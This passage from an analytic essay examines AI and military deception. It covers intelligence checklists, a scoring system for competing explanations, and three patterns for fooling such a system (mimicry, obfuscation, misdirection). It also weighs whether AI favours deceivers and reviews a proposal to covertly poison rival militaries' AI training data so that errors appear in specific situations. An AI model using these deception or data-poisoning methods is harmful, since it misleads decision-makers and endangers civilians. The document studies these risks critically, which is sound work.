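In January 2022 the answers to the first two checklists would have made a bluff look quite likely. Russia wanted concessions from NATO, had plenty of real troops to display, and had caused alarm with a build-up in spring 2021 that did not lead to an invasion. Ukraine's defence minister compared the new build-up with that one. But the same answers fit a real attack disguised as exercises. The checklists can show that an opponent has a reason to deceive and the ability to do it, but not which part of the picture is false.

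The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) lists more detailed questions for each kind of source, such as whether the target knows satellites are watching and whether a report is first-hand. It recommends judging the source and the information separately, since an excellent source may pass on a third-hand rumour. It also says analysts too often leave deception to a separate review. It advises writing down each verdict, which could have helped analysts remember the fabricator warning in the Curveball case.

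### Do these methods improve judgement?

Heuer called the analysis of competing hypotheses "proven", but experiments have been less encouraging. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate. The researchers did, however, cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then combining the estimates of several analysts. Nobody was trying to deceive the analysts, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how the method performs against a deceiver.

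Fleisher and Bensoussan (2007), in *Analysis of Competing Hypothesis*, warn that the method can make an analyst more likely to be deceived. They note that people are bad at reasoning about absent evidence and false evidence, and detecting deception requires both kinds of reasoning. Step 5 may add to the problem because it gives most weight to evidence against an explanation, so one convincing fake can lead the analyst to reject the true explanation. The false papers the British floated ashore in 1943 were such a fake, since they were hard to reconcile with a landing in Sicily. Step 6 should expose the error, but only if the analyst doubts the fake.

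Context checks can still be useful, but these results suggest that filling in a table is no substitute for estimating how likely each sign is under each explanation, including the chance that the opponent faked it.

### What a model could take over

Heuer thought that most people couldn't keep several explanations and all the evidence in mind at once, so he had them write out a table. A computer doesn't have this limit, so a language model could list the signs that each explanation predicts, search for them, and redo the table whenever a new report arrives. It would also need a record of where and when each sensor collected data, because a database of detections alone can't distinguish a railway station with no trains from one that no satellite has photographed.

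Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes a system that can decline to choose an explanation. Abduction means reasoning from observations to whatever would explain them. In this system a language model suggests several explanations, each made up of a few factors, and a program scores them:

score = match × (1 + 0.3 × coherence) ÷ 1.3

Match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the factors are in meaning to the observations. Coherence runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the factors support each other, which depends partly on expert judgement. The system accepts an explanation only if its score passes a threshold and exceeds the score of every incompatible explanation by a set margin. The threshold and margin are higher when a mistake would have worse consequences.

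Pareschi's main example is a cyberattack in which intruders got in through a supplier's software update and waited about 90 days before doing anything else. The system scored three explanations: sophisticated criminals at 0.832, a patient foreign intelligence service at 0.812, and a foreign state imitating criminals at 0.799. All three passed the threshold of 0.75, but the top score led by only 0.02, less than the required margin of 0.10. The system therefore did not choose between them and listed evidence that would help, such as whether the intruders tried to make money from their access.

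Pareschi writes that choosing the top score would have been wrong here. But the scenario is invented, so the example shows how the rule works rather than how often it gives the right result. The system also can't choose an explanation that nobody has suggested, and Pareschi acknowledges that the method has no empirical validation.

A more serious problem for context checks is that the score measures similarity of meaning, and software that does this often handles negation badly. In Pareschi's other example, a disease outbreak, the program's closest match for the factor "school transmission" was an observation that schools had spread little of the illness. The error did no harm because none of the three explanations used that factor. But a military system could count "no field hospitals near the border" as support for an explanation that requires field hospitals. Pareschi suggests that better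 similarity software could reduce such errors. Having a current language model estimate the probability of each sign directly would probably work better still, though this too needs testing.

### Three ways to deceive such a system

Pareschi describes three patterns of deception:

- **Mimicry** means behaving like somebody else, so that the defender blames and responds to the wrong opponent.
- **Obfuscation** means leaving evidence that fits every explanation poorly, so that the defender never reaches a decision. This is an ambiguity-increasing deception.
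- **Misdirection by overcommitment** means finding a wrong explanation that the defender is already inclined to accept and adding evidence for it until the system accepts it too. This is a misleading deception, and it follows Magruder's principle.

Withholding judgement helps against mimicry if the true explanation still scores nearly as well as the false one. It doesn't help against obfuscation, because the opponent wants indecision. It also fails against successful misdirection, in which the false explanation passes the threshold and wins by the required margin. Pareschi accepts that no method can fully protect against an opponent who knows how it works.

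A system that hasn't settled on one explanation can still be useful if it identifies actions that make sense under all of them. In the outbreak example, these were better workplace ventilation and sick leave. For the armour near the border, they might include ordering another satellite pass and checking that the defender's vehicles have fuel. Moving the reserves north would make sense only under some explanations, so it could wait if time allowed.

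Experiments have tested language models on only parts of this task. Schuster and colleagues tested them on conflicting sources, and Shafee and colleagues tested them on deceptive texts, but neither experiment required a model to notice that an expected sign was missing. The 2022 build-up would make a poor test, because any recent model has learned from its training data how it ended. A fairer test would use invented cases, some of them staged by people who know which signs the model checks.

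### When the context is false or missing

A good deceiver fakes the context too, as the Allies did in Operation Fortitude. If the forces are real, as in the Egyptian exercises of 1973, much of the context will also be real. Suppose the opponent in the earlier calculation sends real hospitals and blood to 30 per cent of its exercises, instead of 5 per cent, to make them look threatening. Finding hospitals then raises the estimated chance of an attack to 39 per cent, rather than 79 per cent. But each extra layer of deception takes more resources and gives the defender another chance to find a mistake or intercept an order.

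Poor collection can also make a sign seem to be missing. If the analysts' search would find only half of the hospitals, finding none lowers the chance of an attack from 19 per cent to 13 per cent. A model that treats "not found" as "not there" would lower it to 5 per cent. Such a model will greatly understate the risk, especially in bad weather or when a satellite company is holding back images.

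Heuer warned that analysts who suspect deception can use it to explain anything, and this is the hardest problem to guard against. They can say the opponent put hospitals there for show if they find them, or hid them if they don't. American analysts reasoned this way about the wall at Curveball's site. Ukraine's defence ministry did something similar with the blood, except that it called the reports themselves psychological warfare and denied that the blood was there. Estimating probabilities helps to limit this kind of reasoning. If a particular deception would include visible hospitals 90 per cent of the time, it would lack them only 10 per cent of the time, so not finding them has to count against that explanation. A model can apply this rule if it records its estimates before it sees the evidence and doesn't change them afterwards to protect a preferred explanation.

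## Whether AI favours the deceiver, and what is at stake

A deception that passes context checks takes a lot of planning, which the Allies did by hand for Operation Fortitude. AI could now do much of that planning, but it also helps the target compare sources and spot mistakes, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

### The argument for "fog-of-war machines"

Geist and Blumenthal, two researchers at RAND, argued in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* (2019) that AI helps the deceiver more than the side being deceived. American planners had mostly expected the opposite. In the 1990s one military leader promised that, within the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

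Geist and Blumenthal argue that deceivers have always had an advantage, because they know the truth and know that the target is looking for signs of it. They say deception doesn't already dominate war because planning has been haphazard, commanders have been reluctant to divert resources from fighting, and a deception can backfire if the enemy sees through it. Software that plans well could remove the first obstacle, but it is hard to tell how much bad planning held deception back. Fortitude relied on decoded German messages to show which parts of the story were working, and planning software can't supply those.

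They then argue that machine learning can improve fakes automatically. A generative adversarial network could learn to produce pictures and also the radar or heat signature of an important target. The evidence is strong for generated pictures, text and voices. It is weaker for radar and heat signatures, because software can compute a signature but a physical device still has to produce it in the right place.

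Geist and Blumenthal wondered whether an army could arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment into a scene that neither people nor software could make sense of, much like a generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no object anyone can name. Nobody has publicly shown that this works on a battlefield. RAND's 2022 tests, in which printed patterns stopped working above about 30 metres, suggest that it would be difficult. A baffling scene would also attract closer scrutiny.

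The target, meanwhile, has to combine data from many sensors to follow many objects. According to Geist and Blumenthal, the systems of 2019 did this fairly well in quiet conditions but got worse quickly in heavy noise and clutter. They also relied on built-in assumptions and approximations, which a deceiver could exploit. Some evidence supports this premise, including the Uber crash in Tempe and the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, though the systems Geist and Blumenthal described are now seven years old.

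Their last premise is that the deceiver has better data than the target. A deceiving army can measure its own vehicles from every angle, while the target has to learn from incomplete and possibly false observations. The deceiver can also mix fakes into its genuine radio traffic, so that the target has no clean examples for training a detector. This is plausible, but the target knows its own assessment model far better than the deceiver does.

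Geist and Blumenthal concluded that AI might enable "fog of war machines", automated planners that design deceptions to make an enemy's information less reliable. Armies already use many of the methods these planners would coordinate, including decoys and false signals. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a planner that coordinates them all, although an army that had one would probably keep it secret.

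### RAND's report of January 2026

Burdette and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They concluded that the American military should, among other things, use AI in ways that exploit deception. They call their assessment preliminary, and because Geist is one of the seven authors, it does not independently confirm his earlier argument.

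ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how an AI system would direct swarms of decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic, and reveal some real forces at moments chosen to cause confusion. It would keep adjusting these actions to maximise confusion as the situation changed. This is mainly ambiguity-increasing deception, because it works by giving the enemy too many possible answers to choose between and does not require the tanks to be invisible.

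The report's mathematical argument is that combining sensor data is NP-hard. Suppose three sensors each detect ten vehicles, and software has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. Computers can match two sets of detections efficiently, but no known method quickly finds the best match for three or more sets in every case.

NP-hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van with many stops is also NP-hard, yet companies find good routes every day with methods that don't guarantee the best one. Most of the 13 trillion matches can be ruled out because they pair vehicles that are far apart. A deceiver can make the problem harder by crowding similar decoys together, but working out the best plan for hundreds of decoys, transmitters and real vehicles is probably a very hard computation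 for the deceiver too.

The report's simpler argument, that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, is more convincing. If a real gun and a decoy produce the same readings on every sensor the target owns, better software won't distinguish them. The target needs another sensor, a closer look, or knowledge of how each object behaves over time.

### The case for the finder

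The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) summed up military AI as good for "find and fool". It described AI as better and much faster than people at finding things hidden in clutter, but easy to fool. Finding has changed a lot since then. An intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) said that operators now see a picture that draws on dozens, if not thousands, of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credited closely coordinated intelligence with helping to rescue an American F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April.

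Frequent observation is a serious problem for a deceiver. Suppose a decoy has a 95 per cent chance of passing each inspection. If the inspections are independent, it has about a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 of them, and less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the 96 that fit into a day at 15-minute intervals. But if a decoy that fools a camera once always fools it, the chance stays at 95 per cent all day. Real cases fall between these extremes. More observations help the observer most when they come from different angles or kinds of sensor, or show whether the object ever moves.

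A false story also has to be consistent across channels of information. Five channels form ten pairs that could contradict each other, and 20 channels form 190. An invented brigade, for example, needs rations, telephones and soldiers whose relatives mention them online. A deceiver can use a language model to check the story for contradictions, but only across the channels they know about. The target can search all of its channels, including secret ones, and a single firm contradiction may be enough to expose the deception. In practice the target has to tell contradictions caused by deception from ordinary errors, such as the faulty AIS ship-tracking units that place ships in the Himalayas, so the false story only has to be about as consistent as true information usually is.

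A deceiver also seldom knows which sources feed the target model, how it weighs them, or when its owners last updated it, and may not find out afterwards whether the deception worked. Rehearsing on the same commercial model would help, but the deceiver would still lack the target army's data and instructions. These gaps matter little if a decoy is good enough to look real in any camera's images.

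A fog-of-war machine would also be a tempting target for spies. Its plans would list every decoy and false message, so an enemy who stole them could expose the whole deception at once and learn where the real forces were.

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether sensors have made deception obsolete. Ukraine's surprise attack into Kursk in 2024 counts against the view, reported in Small Wars Journal (2025), that satellites and drones have made the battlefield transparent and cancelled the effects of deception. The attack came as a surprise because Russia failed to work out what the troops in Sumy were for. Much simpler tricks that need no AI also continue. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call that he knew Russian forces would hear.

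More sensors and faster comparison of their data help most against a misleading deception, which has to make all the evidence fit one false story. They help less against an ambiguity-increasing deception, which creates contradictions on purpose. Small Wars Journal describes American work on decoys that "raise the noise floor", so that an enemy detects vague signatures instead of precise targets. An enemy who finds 200 possible guns, of which 20 are real, can't attack efficiently, even though it hasn't been persuaded of anything false.

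Whether the decoys protect the real guns depends on the price of the weapons used against them. Attacking all 200 targets would be ruinous with missiles that each cost ten times as much as a decoy, but the enemy could afford to attack them all with small drones that cost less than a decoy. Cheap robots, which the RAND report predicts will help armies that rely on numbers, could therefore help either side.

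On this evidence, AI probably helps more with confusing an opponent for a few hours near the front than with keeping up a false story for months. An artillery commander may have only minutes to check for deception, while a government watching for an invasion has weeks to order new images and wait for the deceiver to make mistakes.

### What a wrong assessment can cost

A strike on a false target wastes ammunition and can reveal the attacker's guns, as it did at Zhurihe. It can also kill people who live nearby. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that failures in decision-support systems could lead to misidentified targets, more civilian casualties or unintended escalation, even when a person remains formally in control.

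A deception could start an escalation that continues after people discover the deception. Suppose a model mistakes staged activity for preparations to attack, and its owners mobilise. The opponent's model then detects a real mobilisation and treats it as an indicator of attack. By the time somebody exposes the deception, both sides are responding to genuine preparations. A third party that wanted a war between them could also start this process by posting a false report.

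Nuclear weapons make this more dangerous, but experts have described the danger in nearly opposite ways. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a RAND working group's concern about AI's ability to find hidden weapons. Deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, and faster analysis of more sensor data could weaken that belief. If deception is more effective than detection, hidden missiles should be safer and both sides should be calmer.

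Geist and Blumenthal nevertheless predicted "a more jittery world", because countries would no longer be able to judge the balance of forces. Even a sincere offer of inspections might look staged. They expected more vigilance, more spending and more exhaustion from constant readiness. Both predictions are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence. A country that worries about losing its missiles benefits from good hiding places, while its neighbour worries about how many missiles are in them. Which of these fears matters more may depend on the weapons.

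Demanding stronger evidence before acting helps an army avoid responding to a false attack, but makes it more likely to miss a real one. Deception worsens this trade-off by making the readings from real and false attacks more alike, so no threshold separates them well.

Distrust can cause commanders to miss an attack even when the model detects it. Suppose a model issues ten warnings in a year, and five are correct. An opponent then stages enough activity to trigger 40 more false warnings. The model still detects all five real threats, but only one warning in ten is now correct. If commanders stop responding to the warnings, the opponent no longer needs to hide a real attack from the model.

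### Declining confidence in data

Bradley described a wider form of this problem at a conference in Honolulu in August 2026. According to Defense One, he said hostile users of simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He expected this to harm both operations and the country's ability to unite against an attack. He joked that his own staff had been playing AI pranks, and said outsiders probably couldn't have told the results from real material.

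A military official who works on counter-intelligence told Defense One that every source would become increasingly suspect. These are the impressions of experienced people, not measurements, and Bradley had just described a successful mission that depended on shared data. They may still be right about the trend, and a fake can slow leaders down even if they don't believe it.

Institutions can also weaken a warning. A former State Department official told Defense One that the Trump administration had given up important means of detecting foreign influence. The official expected the remaining analysts to report less of what they noticed, because doing so would not help their careers. An assessment model can't correct for this if it relies on those analysts to label false material.

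War on the Rocks calls synthetic content an existential challenge to the open sources military planners depend on. That description seems too strong when planners are tracking vehicles, since an army can order its own satellite pictures. It fits better when they are judging what a population thinks, because they infer this partly from social media and satellite pictures can't show it.

Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data for military ends could have profound effects on civilians. A deceiver who corrupts a shared source can't easily limit the damage to an opposing army. A false warship track on AIS, for example, may reach a tanker's crew as well as an enemy's model. Aid workers use satellite pictures after a flood, and the chatbots that people consult about their health are trained on public web pages.

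### Lawful ruses and forbidden perfidy

The law of war permits most military deception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender, or posing as a civilian or a wounded soldier, in order to attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is bound by the older Hague Regulations, which forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously".

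Inflatable tanks, fake radio traffic and staged exercises are therefore lawful in themselves. Faking an army's medical support is legally riskier. A deceiver who put a red cross on empty tents to make an attack look imminent would probably break a separate rule against misusing the emblem, even if nobody was hurt.

States wrote these rules with human opponents in mind. If soldiers disguise an armed truck as an ambulance so that a vision model ignores it, and then fire from it, the case looks much like ordinary perfidy, because the model's owners hold their fire believing that the truck has legal protection. A pattern that makes a model label a tank as a bus is harder to classify. Anyone who looked would see a tank, but it may be that nobody did, and the treaty's wording doesn't settle whether the deceiver has betrayed anybody's trust.

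### Who answers for civilians at a false location?

Suppose an army hides its guns and tricks the enemy's AI model into reporting that they are beside a block of flats. The enemy fires and kills the residents. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), by Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, examines who is responsible. Corn points out that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over several inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

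One possible test is control. The Oslo Manual, a statement of the law written by experts, holds that a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. Someone who takes over an enemy missile and steers it into the flats has therefore broken the law, just as if they had launched it. If the two sides are fighting for control when the missile hits the flats, it may be impossible to say who is responsible.

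False data is a weaker form of influence, because the enemy still chooses whether to fire. Corn thinks it is much harder to argue that corrupting the enemy's decisions amounts to controlling the weapon. Treating it as control could also excuse the side that fires from checking its target. The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even when a model has labelled it with high confidence.

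The deceiver may still bear some responsibility. The protocol requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations, and according to Corn, the Oslo Manual allows for responsibility when the harm is foreseeable. The case for responsibility is strongest when the deceiver chooses the location. Putting dummy guns beside flats when an empty field would work equally well exposes the residents to an obvious danger for no military benefit. It is harder to blame a deceiver who only jams a sensor and can't predict where the enemy will fire.

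A fog-of-war machine could make it harder to establish that harm was foreseeable. If software chooses hundreds of false locations an hour, its operators may not know that one of them is a school. They could reduce this risk by giving the software a map of places it must never indicate, much as armies keep lists of sites they must not attack. Corn leaves open what precautions the law requires from people who use such systems, and how carefully the other side must check the origin of its data.

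### The proposal to poison opponents' data

Some American writers want their government to corrupt opponents' AI models before a war starts. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, proposes that American agencies secretly put false examples into the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, so that it would, for instance, misidentify American vehicles. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

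Conti would do this under Title 50, the part of American law that governs covert action, which requires a formal decision by the president and notification of Congress. He argues that poisoning takes the attacker far less effort than it takes the victim, who has to search huge amounts of data for a few bad items. Even a suspicion of poisoning might make an opponent return to slower human analysis. He suggests that planners voluntarily follow wartime principles in peacetime by targeting only military systems and designing the fault to appear only in specific military situations.

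Conti concedes that opponents could retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military uses public, commercial and foreign data. Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoning in its own systems, and criticises the detection tools the Pentagon funds for looking for fake media rather than poisoning. Conti also accepts that poisoning could reduce trust in AI worldwide, but thinks that protecting American troops justifies this.

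He also claims only that poisoning may raise the chance of a mistake. Even this is uncertain, because the poisoning experiments described earlier don't show that an outsider could plant a lasting, specific error in a military vision model that its owners test before use.

The risk to civilians seems a stronger objection than Conti allows. He expects that opponents might keep using a damaged system if it still destroyed things, and that they would blame the United States for any civilians it killed. He treats this mainly as a reputational problem. But a model that has learned to misidentify American vehicles may also misidentify civilian vehicles as targets. If American officials foresaw this and went ahead, they would deserve some of the blame.

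An opponent's discovery of the poisoning could also start the war it was meant to help win. Conti compares poisoning to the secret preparations that special forces make before an operation. An opponent who found false data in a warning system during a crisis could reasonably see it the same way, as a sign that an attack was coming.

Peacetime law does not clearly settle whether a state may poison another's data. International law forbids states from coercing each other in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that whether poisoning breaks this rule depends on what the attacker intends it to achieve, not on whether the data is public or private. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* adds that sabotage usually causes visible damage soon afterwards, while poisoned data may have no effect until someone uses the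 model years later. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol affects few civilians, but poisoning data that armies and civilians share can harm both, and by the time the harm appears it may be impossible to prove who caused it.
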